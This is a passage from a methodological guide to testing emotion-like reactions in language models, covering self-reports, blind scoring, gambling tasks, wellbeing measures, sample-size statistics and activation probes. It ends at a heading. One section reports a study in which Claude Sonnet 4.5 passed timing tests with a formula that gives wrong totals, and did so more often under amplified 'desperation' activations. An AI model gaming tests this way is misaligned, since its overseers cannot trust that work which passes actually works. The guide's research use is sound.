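People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched human ratings poorly. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity was the best of the five self-reported measures, but it barely predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

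Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the low correlations between the models' self-descriptions and those ratings. With that noise, even a perfectly accurate self-description would have reached a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.78, and four of the five traits fell far below that. The models were not answering at random either, since their answers were highly consistent across runs and across items on the same trait. If a model reports the same level of anxiety every time, the rating is repeatable, but a tester still needs other evidence that it is accurate.

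*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, February 2026) found a similar gap in a different set of 25 models. The researchers turned statements from human questionnaires into situations in which a user asks for advice. In one, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, but everyone in the human comparison group preferred to wait.

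The study compared the models' self-reports with their advice, using only situations that divided people. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison is rough, because the wording of a situation determines how tempting the impulsive option is. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others. The study measured advice to users, so it does not show how impulsively the models would act themselves.

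Both studies compared different models' lasting tendencies, while an emotion test compares one model's reactions to two different messages. A model that misjudges its usual caution might still report a change accurately if it misjudges by the same amount each time. The studies do not rule this out, but they give testers no reason to assume it.

### Scoring tone without knowing the condition

A rater judging tone may find sadness in an ordinary sentence if they know that the model has just read about a death. *Blind* scoring prevents this. The rater sees only the model's replies, with those from both conditions mixed in random order. The instructions should not mention what the tester expects to find. The same applies when the rater is another language model, because a description of the hypothesis in its prompt would be a demand cue.

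Sometimes a reply reveals which condition it came from. For example, "I'm so sorry about your mother" shows which message came first. The tester can instead score a later reply on an unrelated subject, such as the model's explanation of its fire estimate, and delete any reference to the mother. To check the blinding, raters can guess which condition each reply came from. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they do much better, the tester should ask what they noticed. The tester can remove a mention of the hospital, but should keep gloomy wording because it may be part of the reaction being measured.

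A test needs more than one rater. In Contreras's study, people agreed only modestly about individual responses, with agreement scores from 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. Each model's average rating was more reliable because it typically combined about 37 ratings.

Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but they have their own biases. Their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If a distressing message makes replies shorter, a judge whose tone ratings also depend on length could mistake the change in length for a change in mood. Testers should report reply length and check whether the difference in tone remains among replies of similar length.

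Model judges may also share a bias with the model under test. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats the pattern as suggestive. Language models may represent a good assistant in similar ways, which would explain the pattern. The model's own rating and another model's tone score could then agree and both be wrong, so people should score at least a sample of the replies.

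Narrow questions are easier to judge reliably. The judge in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study only had to decide which of two written actions a reply recommended, and it matched the researchers' labels in all 100 cases they checked. Rating frustration from 0 to 10 leaves much more room for interpretation.

Counts of emotional words can be misleading. Contreras tried to measure guardedness by counting phrases typical of refusals, but people rated the models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. Researchers therefore need to check a list of sad words against human ratings before relying on it.

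### Tasks that never mention emotion

An early attempt to measure behaviour, *Risk and prosocial behavioral cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots* (2024), gave ChatGPT positive, negative or neutral scenarios and then asked about investments and helping others. The answers differed between the three conditions more clearly with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The method improved on questionnaires by not asking about feelings, but it measured only stated choices, which had no consequences.

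Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes another early experiment, a game in which researchers told nine models that they could earn points but that some options came with pain. Some models gave up points when the stated pain was intense. The idea comes from research in which animals choose between getting food and avoiding pain.

An animal in such an experiment faces something painful, but the models were only told that pain would follow. A model could avoid an option labelled "pain" because it has learned that people avoid pain. The game therefore tested how a description of pain affects a choice, and provides little evidence about whether an upsetting event changes later behaviour.

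Another method from animal research is easier to adapt. Researchers train an animal to approach one signal for a reward and to stay away from another to avoid a punishment. They then present a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a negative state are more likely to stay away from it, an effect known as *judgement bias*.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) proposes a text version for language models. The tester collects ambiguous situations that a neutral model interprets favourably about half the time. For example, a manager asks an employee to stay behind after a meeting, and the tester asks the model whether praise or criticism is more likely to follow. Williams would change the model's internal activity to see whether its interpretations change, but the same items would also work after an upsetting message.

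Mood also affects people's attention, memory and sensitivity to losses. Williams examined three prominent studies of pleasant and unpleasant states in language models and found that none had tested for any of these effects. Williams also points out that role-play could explain a positive result. Models are trained on text that describes bad moods making people pessimistic, so they could produce the same bias by playing a character in a bad mood.

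### Anger in the Iowa Gambling Task

The gambling experiment by Ho and colleagues (July 2026) is a detailed example of a behavioural test. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 times from four decks:

| Deck | Gain per draw | Losses | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent and smaller | Loses money |
| B | $100 | Rare and larger | Loses money |
| C | $50 | Frequent and smaller | Makes money |
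| D | $50 | Rare and larger | Makes money |

The main score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. The researchers varied which letters belonged to the good decks because the models strongly favoured certain letters on their first draw. Option order can therefore distort behaviour as well as ratings.

Each emotional game began with a new conversation in which the model was asked how it was feeling. The researchers filled in its answer with a scene of about 100 words that the model had already written.

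Four models played the game in three versions. In the *Query* version, the prompt listed all previous results. In *ReAct*, the model wrote a short line of reasoning before each choice. In *Reflexion*, the model kept notes on strategy and updated them as it played. Models learned at the pace closest to human players in the *Reflexion* version. Each of the 12 combinations of model and version had 18 runs with an anger scene and 18 without a scene, using matching payoffs.

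In the emotion check, the ratings were broadly human-like, and three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time. The rating prompt specified the emotion expressed in the text, not the rater's own, so the check established that the scenes were angry or sad, but not that writing or reading them had changed anything else about the model.

The human benchmark was a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues, in which happy players improved faster at first than sad ones. The models showed no comparable average difference. Ho and colleagues examined anger most closely because its ratings were strong and tightly clustered. They compared games with and without anger on four outcomes for each of the 12 combinations, giving 48 comparisons. Only two reached p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 2.4. Both came from Qwen3-4B with ReAct, whose average profit fell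 from 18% to roughly zero.

These results do not rule out every effect. With Reflexion, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about three or four choices or more in a block of 20, so the evidence against an effect is weakest for the version that learned most like people. Without anger, Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct drew equally from good and bad decks in every game, so it showed no learning that an emotion could speed up or slow down.

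Having found no average effect, the researchers looked for effects of anger that depended on the model or on how the game had started. GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion showed one. In games that began with mostly bad draws, it recovered less over the next 20 rounds if it was in the anger condition. To investigate, the researchers fitted a formula to its choices:

probability of choosing deck d ∝ exp(βμ + γσ)

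Here μ is the average past result from deck d, and σ is larger for decks the model has tried less often. A high β means the model's choices closely follow past results, and a high γ means it tends to choose unfamiliar decks. With anger, β was lower in rounds 21 to 30, which fits the researchers' conclusion that anger made the model less sensitive to penalties. The pattern was similar but weak in Qwen3-4B and absent in Llama-3.1-8B.

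In the Query version, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier. A model counted as having settled once it started a run of three identical choices. The effect was large (d = -1.29, p = 0.0003) and would be hard to dismiss as chance even after allowing for all 12 combinations. But anger delayed settling in GPT-oss-20b.

These conditional effects are limited evidence of resemblance to people, for three reasons. The researchers looked for them after the main result was negative, so the effects need confirmation in new runs. The games without anger had no scene, so an unemotional scene of the same length might have had the same effect. De Vries and colleagues compared happy and sad players, so their study provides no benchmark for anger.

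### "AI Wellbeing": several measures at once

Ho and colleagues found that ratings and behaviour did not match. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (April 2026) reports that several measures increasingly agree as models become larger. The researchers measured what they call *functional wellbeing*, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

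They put transcripts of conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them. According to Williams, they did this with 56 models, counting those tested with images and audio as well as text. They then used several measures:

- **Choice.** The model says which of two conversations made it "more happy / less sad".
- **Rating.** The model rates how happy a conversation made it, from 1 to 7.
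- **Behaviour.** The model can end a conversation by using a special tool.
- **Tone.** The researchers check whether the sentiment of the model's replies changes.

From the choices, the researchers calculated a score for each type of conversation, with a zero point separating good experiences from bad ones. These are some of the scores that the Center for AI Safety published:

| Type of conversation | Score |
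|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | -0.33 |
| User in crisis | -1.34 |
| User trying to make the model break its rules | -1.63 |

The correlation between choices and ratings averaged 0.47 across 42 models, a moderate agreement in which one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The correlation was stronger in more capable models. Models were also more likely to end low-scoring conversations, though Williams notes that this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

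The researchers take the growing agreement as a sign that the measures reflect one underlying property. The measures could also agree because of the text the models learned from. Human writing often describes people enjoying thanks and resenting insults. A model that has learned this can use it to choose between conversations, rate them and decide when someone would want to leave. A more capable model would apply the same knowledge more consistently, so this explanation also predicts closer agreement in larger models.

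Williams similarly objects that asking which conversation made a model happier assumes that it can be happy, and may prompt it to play a character who can. Williams also offers a simpler explanation for the behaviour. A model that has learned to recognise inappropriate requests might end such conversations and also report that they made it sad. This explains reactions to attempts to make the model break its rules better than it explains reactions to tedious tasks, which break no rules. The reactions to tedious tasks could come from what people have written about boring work.

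The researchers also created *euphorics*, inputs optimised to be chosen when the AI picks between two experiences. These inputs also raised happiness ratings and improved the tone of replies, although they were not optimised for either. The Center for AI Safety regards this as evidence of a shared underlying property.

The evidence from the written euphorics is weak. One of them lists sunlight, laughter and warm tea, along with words such as "happy" and "content", so a higher happiness rating may only repeat the text's wording. The image versions are more interesting because they look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling faces and hearts. The models may have been responding to pleasant content that people cannot see.

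Reversing the method produces *dysphorics*, inputs optimised to be as unpleasant as possible. The researchers made some to validate their measures, but they warn against doing more of this work without strong support from the research community. Dysphorics are also of little use for comparing models with people, because if an image looks like noise to a person, there is no human reaction to compare with the model's.

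### Choosing measures that could disagree

A second measure adds little if whatever distorts the first one distorts it too. Before starting the runs, the tester should choose at least two measures and name a rival explanation under which one would change and the other would not. Two anxiety questionnaires fail this rule, because emotional words in the message could raise the scores on both. A self-rating combined with the fire estimate passes it:

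| Explanation | Self-rated tension | Fire estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the vocabulary of the message | Rises | No change |
| The model denies feelings, but its risk estimates become gloomier | No change | Rises |
| The message causes a reaction like the human one | Rises | Rises |
| The model plays an upset character | Rises | Rises |

The tester should also decide beforehand which measure will answer the main question, and report both measures regardless of the results. Even if both rise, the last two explanations remain possible. To tell them apart, the tester can compare the results with those from instances told to act upset, or examine the model's internal activity.

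## How many runs are enough

In the five-chat test, Claude wrote the dentist letter for the two least remorseful men and for none of the others. If remorse made no difference and two of the five chats were going to produce a letter anyway, the letters would go to those two men one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two chats out of five. Letters for only the two most remorseful men would have looked just as meaningful, so the chance of a pattern that looks meaningful is one in five.

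A match by chance is more likely if the tester chooses the outcome after reading the transcripts. Besides the letter, Cargill compared Claude's warmth, its examples of valid excuses, its offers of other help and the quality of the letters. If a tester would report any of five unrelated features that lined up with remorse, and each had a one in ten chance of doing so, at least one would line up 41% of the time (1 - 0.9⁵). Features of the same reply are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still well above 10%. The result would be more convincing if the tester named the letter as the outcome beforehand and then repeated all five chats. If each round produced two letters, the same pattern would appear in both rounds by chance only once in 100 times. Cargill asks for help with a proper experiment.

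*The Bridge Experiments*, a post that LessWrong automatically rejected, describes nine conditions tested on Claude Opus 4.5, with two paired instances in each. In one condition, both instances were asked for a web page that captured their essence. One wrote 198 lines, and the other, which was told to pause first, wrote 66. But two instances with identical prompts might have differed just as much. The author rightly describes the observations as hypothesis-generating, since they can suggest what to test with more runs.

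### Four sources of variation

"More runs" is only part of the answer, because a model's answers vary for several reasons.

| What varies | Example | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The same prompt gives 30 once and 40 the next time | More runs |
| Wordings | The tester asks "how likely" or "what is the chance" | More wordings |
| Stimuli | The bad news is a death or a lost job | More stimuli |
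| Models | One developer's model reacts and another's does not | More models |

Running the message about the mother's death more times cannot show whether other sad messages have the same effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every rerun, the second is not reliably better. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 from set to set.

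For *n* stimuli with *K* runs each, the uncertainty of the overall average is:

variance of the average = (variance between stimuli + variance between runs / K) / n

Running each question more times reduces only the part of the average's variance that comes from differences between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the average by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs could reduce it by more than two-thirds, and reducing it further would require more questions.

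Repeated runs are still worthwhile. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, scores usually varied more between runs than between questions, so averaging several runs made the comparison much more sensitive. The largest source of variation depends on the material. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that individual scores on a varied set of conversations varied most because of differences between scenarios. On a set of therapy conversations scored by the same criteria, differences between scenarios were ten to a hundred times smaller, and differences between the judges mattered most.

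Variation caused by the wording of prompts is easy to overlook. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 17 models, with five runs each. Answers were fairly stable when the researchers rephrased the statements but much less so when they reversed the order of the options. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates how much researchers understate uncertainty when they ignore the choice of judge and the phrasing of prompts. In its applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors (estimates of how far a result typically falls from the true value) were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data makes the problem worse, because the usual standard error keeps shrinking while the ignored variation stays the same.

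### The basic sample-size formulas

In the simplest test, one group of runs, or *arm*, receives the emotional message and another receives the neutral one. The tester chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. They also choose the *power*, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For averages, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is:

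n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives about 63 runs per arm for d = 0.5 and about 393 for d = 0.2.

The formula also gives the smallest effect a finished study could detect with 80% power. With 18 independent runs per arm, as in each comparison in the Iowa Gambling Task study by Ho and colleagues, that effect is d = 2.8 × √(2/18), or about 0.93. An effect half that size would usually be missed.

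In the warehouse example, the same 7-point gap was d = 1.75 for the model and d = 0.35 for people. Six or seven runs per group are therefore enough to test the model on that one pair of messages, but the human experiment needs about 129 people per group.

An outcome such as writing or refusing a letter is a proportion, which needs another formula:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 - p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂))]² / (p₁ - p₂)²

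Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and p is their average. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 62 runs per arm. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculator for proportions and a simulation for when both arms use the same items.

### When 400 runs are worth 45

These formulas assume independent observations, but answers to the same stimulus tend to resemble each other. Let *m* be the number of runs per stimulus and *ρ* the share of the total variance that comes from differences between stimuli. The number of runs the test needs is then larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

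design effect = 1 + (m - 1)ρ

With ten stimuli, 40 runs each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 400 runs give about as much information as 45 independent ones. More runs on the same ten stimuli would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent runs cannot exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50. Spreading the 400 runs over 100 stimuli, with four runs each, would raise that number to 250.

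In a test with paired versions, the relevant variation is how much the *effect* differs between stimuli. If stories about hospitals produce higher risk estimates than stories about offices, subtracting each story's neutral version removes that difference, but it doesn't remove any difference in how much the emotional versions shift the estimates.

The correction can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Paraphrases cause the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and counted them as 30 independent items, not 180.

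Kaplan also compared two independent sets of answers from the same version of a model. This is a *null test*, because the true difference is zero. On one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the expected 5%. A tester can do the same with two arms that both receive the neutral message. If "significant" differences turn up much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small.

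The simplest correct analysis produces one number per stimulus. The tester averages the runs for each version, subtracts the neutral average from the emotional one, and tests whether these differences are above zero on average. A *mixed-effects model* does something similar while keeping every run in the data:

answer = baseline + effect of emotion + stimulus's own baseline + stimulus's own effect + random variation between runs

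The analysis can also include terms for wordings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler version, with a separate baseline for each group of related questions, as a generalisation of the usual correction for clustering. This version assumes that answers are equally alike within every group, so the paper recommends checking it against that correction. An emotion test needs a term for each stimulus's effect. Without it, the analysis would treat 40 runs of one unusually upsetting story as strong evidence about stories in general.

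Neither method can make a few models represent all models, so a tester with three should analyse each separately.

### Getting more information from each run

If a model answers with a single token and the tester can see the token probabilities, repeated runs are unnecessary for that prompt. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.2, its average answer is exactly 3.7. Miller recommends this method where possible. It does not work when the model writes out reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning.

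Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove random variation. If a model writes the letter in 60% of runs after a neutral message and 70% after a distressing one, a temperature of 0 could make it write the letter every time after either message, and the effect would disappear.

Pairing runs that use the same random seed leaves the temperature unchanged. The random draws then tend to pick the same tokens in both runs, so their answers are more likely to differ only where the prompts changed the probabilities. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare different models on the same questions. The method reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the models were similar, but by almost nothing when they were very different.

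An emotion test that compares two prompts on one model may need fewer runs if both replies are generated with the same random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar method, reusing the random numbers from one output to generate an alternative version. If the paired answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 - *r*. With *r* = 0.6, the 63 runs per prompt for *d* = 0.5 become about 25. The reduction is likely to be largest for short answers, because once the two replies differ by one token, their contexts differ too, and over a long reply the correlation may disappear. Many commercial services don't let testers control the random numbers.

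### Correcting for many comparisons

A test with 20 independent outcomes and no real effects has a 64% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05. *Holm's method* limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four outcomes, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant.

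For example, if four outcomes have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method suits a small number of claims that each need to be right, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for effects to test again. Either method must include every comparison the tester made. *evalci* enforces this for comparisons between models by correcting across all pairs, including any a user might prefer not to report.

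### Fixing the plan in advance

Correction methods cannot account for analyses that the tester would have tried if the first one had failed. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much such choices can matter when models replace survey respondents. Cummins repeated a well-known study with 66 defensible combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and background information. The 53 combinations that gave usable results ranged in their agreement with the human data from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

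In another experiment, Cummins tried 252 combinations of settings to reproduce a correlation of 0.26 between two attitude scales. The best combination gave 0.24. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, with every other setting unchanged, gave -0.18.

Choosing the best combination and then reporting how well it matches people is therefore misleading. Cummins split the human data in half to show this. In the first half, the best combination produced a correlation of 0.169, almost identical to the human correlation of 0.165. In the second half, the same combination produced -0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. The sample had only 85 people, so both halves were noisy, but a researcher who looked only at the first half would have reported a nearly perfect match.

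These studies asked models to imitate particular respondents, so the size of the problem may differ in emotion tests. But a tester choosing between models, temperatures and wordings has the same freedom. The remedy is *preregistration*, which means depositing a dated plan in a public archive before collecting the data. For an emotion test, the plan should contain:

- the exact prompts, including the order of answer options
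- the model version, temperature and reasoning setting
- the human benchmark and the measure of agreement with it
- the number of stimuli, wordings and runs, and when to stop
- the rules for refusals and unusable answers
- the primary outcome and its analysis

The reasoning setting belongs on the list because it can change the result. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about situations in which it could gain unnecessary resources or access. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the share was only about 1 point lower. An emotion test might likewise find a reaction in one mode and miss it in the other.

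When several set-ups are reasonable, the tester can register all of them and report the result for each, as Cummins recommends. A reaction that appears in 50 of 60 set-ups is more believable than one that appears only at a temperature of 0.7. If the tester needs to tune the set-up, they should tune it on one part of the human data and test it on another.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show likeness

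Finding no significant difference between a model and people does not show that the two are alike, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. The smaller or noisier a study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

In a hypothetical test, people's fire estimates rise by 7 points after the upsetting message, with a standard error of 2.5, and the model's rise by 3 points, with a standard error of 1. The difference is -4 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 1²) = 2.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from -9.3 to +1.3. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But it also includes -7, the difference expected if the model did not react at all, so the interval cannot be used to distinguish a human-sized reaction from none.

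An equivalence test can show whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin, say 3 points in either direction. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one against each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. In this example the interval runs from -8.4 to +0.4, so the tester cannot claim equivalence within 3 points.

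The margin has to be smaller than the human effect. With a margin of 8 points, a model whose estimates never changed could count as equivalent to people whose estimates rose by 7 points. Researchers also have to fix the margin before they know the results. Kaplan used a margin of 5 percentage points as a reference, but acknowledges that he had not fixed it before the measurements. He therefore also reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy, so that readers can apply their own standard. For the fire estimates, that margin is 8.4 points.

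Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true shifts are identical, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires a standard error of about the margin divided by 2.93. With a margin of 3 points and a human standard deviation of 20, the test needs about 760 people in each group, even if the tester knows the model's shift exactly. At EmotionBench's rate of £0.30 per response, 1,520 people would cost about £460.

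### Refusals and silent updates

A refusal leaves an answer missing from the data, and may itself be part of the reaction. Suppose 60 instances receive each message. After the neutral one, all 60 give a fire estimate, and the average is 31. After the distressing one, 50 give an estimate, with an average of 36, and 10 decline. Ignoring the refusals gives a shift of 5 points. But if the missing answers had all been 0, the shift would have been -1, and if they had all been 100, about +16. The tester should report how many instances refused after each message and check whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about the missing answers.

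Refusals can also make a whole set-up look better or worse than it is. In the study that Cummins repeated, 13 of the 66 combinations gave no usable overall result, mainly because models refused to predict people's age, gender or race. Jung and colleagues gave strict instructions about the answer format to reduce refusals. An emotion test can use such instructions too, if both arms receive the same ones. Asking again until the model answers is risky, because one arm may get more attempts than the other. The tester should put any limit on retries in the plan and report how often retries were needed.

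Developers also sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a tester ran all the distressing messages on Monday and all the neutral ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like an emotional effect.

The tester should therefore use a dated model version where one exists and alternate between the arms throughout the experiment. Alternating helps even without an update, since Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Repeating a few fixed questions each day can reveal larger changes. With an open model, the tester can avoid updates by keeping a copy of the weights.

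### A run plan for the redesigned five-chat test

The plan below is for the redesigned test, in which a law-clinic volunteer passes on a client's statement. The test measures whether the model writes the dentist letter for the unrelated tenant more or less often when the client blames the person he hurt.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Stimuli | 40 sets, each with a different offence and a harmless counterpart, such as breaking a wife's arm and checking her figures |
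| Conditions in each set | Offence or harmless act; the client blames himself or the other person |
| Varied equally in every condition | The client follows or ignores advice; five wordings of the volunteer's request |
| Runs | 20 per condition in each set: 2 statements about advice × 5 wordings × 2 repeats |
| Primary outcome | Whether the model writes a usable letter for the tenant |
| Secondary outcomes | The same client's letter, and both letters after a plain record of the facts, with Holm's correction |
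| Manipulation check | Ratings of anger and several other emotions, in five separate copies per condition |
| Refusals | Count as "no letter"; the tester replaces only runs lost to technical failures |
| Stopping rule | Stop when all scheduled runs are complete, and do not compare conditions before then |

Running each of the 40 sets 20 times in each of the four conditions takes 3,200 runs for the primary outcome. The secondary outcomes add 9,600 runs, and the manipulation check, done after both the statements and the plain records, adds 1,600, for a total of 14,400. Each run needs only one short reply from the model because the earlier turns are prewritten.

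For each set, the tester calculates:

effect = (change in letters after the offence) - (change in letters after the harmless act)

Each change is the percentage of letters when the client blames the other person minus the percentage when he blames himself. Suppose the percentage is 45% when he blames the other person and 30% when he blames himself after the offence, and 33% and 30% after the harmless act. The changes are 15 and 3 points, and the effect is the difference between them, 12 points. The main analysis tests whether the average of the 40 effects differs from zero.

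The number of sets comes from a version of Miller's formula. Suppose the true effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, a variance of 0.04 when written as proportions. Random variation in the four conditions adds at most 4 × 0.25 / 20 = 0.05. To detect an effect of 15 points, the test needs:

n = 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.05) / 0.15² ≈ 32 sets

Using 40 sets leaves some room for error and lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 13 points. Doubling the runs per condition would lower it to 11 points. Doubling the number of sets instead would lower it to 9 with the same total number of runs, so a tester with a larger budget should write more stimuli.

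The 20-point figure is a guess, so a pilot with about five other sets should come first. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* recommends a small pilot because it shows which design change would improve precision most. Five sets give only a rough estimate of how much effects vary, so the tester should plan for somewhat more variation than the pilot finds. In the pilot, the model should also write the tenant's letter in roughly 20 to 80% of neutral runs. If it always or never writes the letter, the tester needs a stronger or weaker excuse than a dentist's appointment. The pilot runs do not count towards the result.

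The tester waits until all the runs are finished before comparing conditions, because repeated checking produces false positives. A tester who checks after each fifth of the data and stops at the first p < 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. In case the developer updates the model midway, the tester runs all the conditions of one set, in random order, before starting the next. The sets completed before an update then remain valid comparisons, and the tester reports the results from before and after it separately.

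The human benchmark needs the same statements and the same decision about the tenant. With one statement per person and 20 people for each condition in each set, the experiment needs 3,200 people. It could detect a human effect of about 13 points if effects vary between sets as much in people as they do in the model.

This would be enough to compare the direction of the two effects, but not their size. If the difference between the model's effect and the human one also varies by 20 points between sets, the smallest margin for an equivalence test with 80% power is about 17 points. If the human effect were 15 points, a model with no reaction could pass. A margin of half the human effect, 7.5 points, would require about 210 sets and 17,000 people.

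## Checking outputs against internal activity

A tester who judges a reaction only by a model's answers can go wrong in two ways. The model may write an upset reply because the prompt calls for an upset character. Or a change inside the model may alter its behaviour without showing in its wording.

Anthropic's emotion-concept study, published in April 2026, contains a good example of the second problem. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a program that adds up lists of numbers quickly enough to pass some tests. No program that worked for every list could meet the time limit for the longest one. But the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, so Claude could pass by using a formula that gives wrong totals for most other lists. It took this shortcut in 30% of runs. It did so in every run when the researchers strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation,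 and in none when they weakened the pattern.

The published transcript from the runs with a strengthened desperation pattern shows no sign of desperation. Weakening a pattern associated with calm also made Claude cheat every time, but in the transcript from those runs, it wrote partly in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. A rater scoring tone would probably have noticed the loss of calm and missed the desperation.

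### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In early layers these numbers mostly reflect the token itself, but in later layers they increasingly reflect the context and what the model is about to write.

Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space, so activations lie further along the "sad" direction when the text involves sadness. A probe measures how far the activations lie along such a direction.

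Reading activations requires access to the model's weights. Outside researchers can therefore probe open models, but only the developer can probe a closed model such as Claude. Other testers see only its outputs.

### Building a probe from contrasting texts

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four states in eight open models. For wellbeing, which they treated as a scale from sad to happy, they worked as follows:

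1. They chose 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is.
2. They had the model answer each question twice, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad.
3. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer.
4. They subtracted the average for the sad answers from the average for the happy ones, which gave a direction for each layer.
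5. They tried these directions on 40 new texts, half happy and half sad, and kept the layer that separated the two halves best.

Suppose each text's activations are two numbers instead of thousands, and the happy answers average (3, 1) while the sad ones average (1, 2). The direction is the happy average minus the sad average, (2, -1). To score a new text, the tester multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A text at (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (-1) = 3. The happy average scores 5 and the sad average 0, so this text is somewhat closer to the happy answers.

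The actual calculation also divides each number in the direction by how much that number varies among answers of the same kind. Gemma 3 models need this correction because one of their coordinates varies far more than the others. Without it, happy and sad texts received similar scores in many layers, or scores in the wrong order.

The second step is the weak point for a study of emotion. The instructions for sad answers were to be profoundly sad and included the statement "you are not acting", but a model can follow such instructions by acting. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure something closer to expressed emotion than to an independent internal state.

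To build probes for emotions, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, about 205,000 in total. The prompt prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and dialogue. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. These probes depend less on vocabulary than probes built from texts that name the emotion, but they are based on fictional characters' emotions.

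Whichever method testers use, they should build the probe from different stimuli than the ones in their test. A direction computed from the message about the mother's death and its neutral version would partly measure the topics of death and hospitals, so it would separate the two messages even if the model had no emotion-like reaction. Pairs of scenes on many other subjects, such as those in *AIPsy-Affect*, are a safer source.

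### Checking the probe

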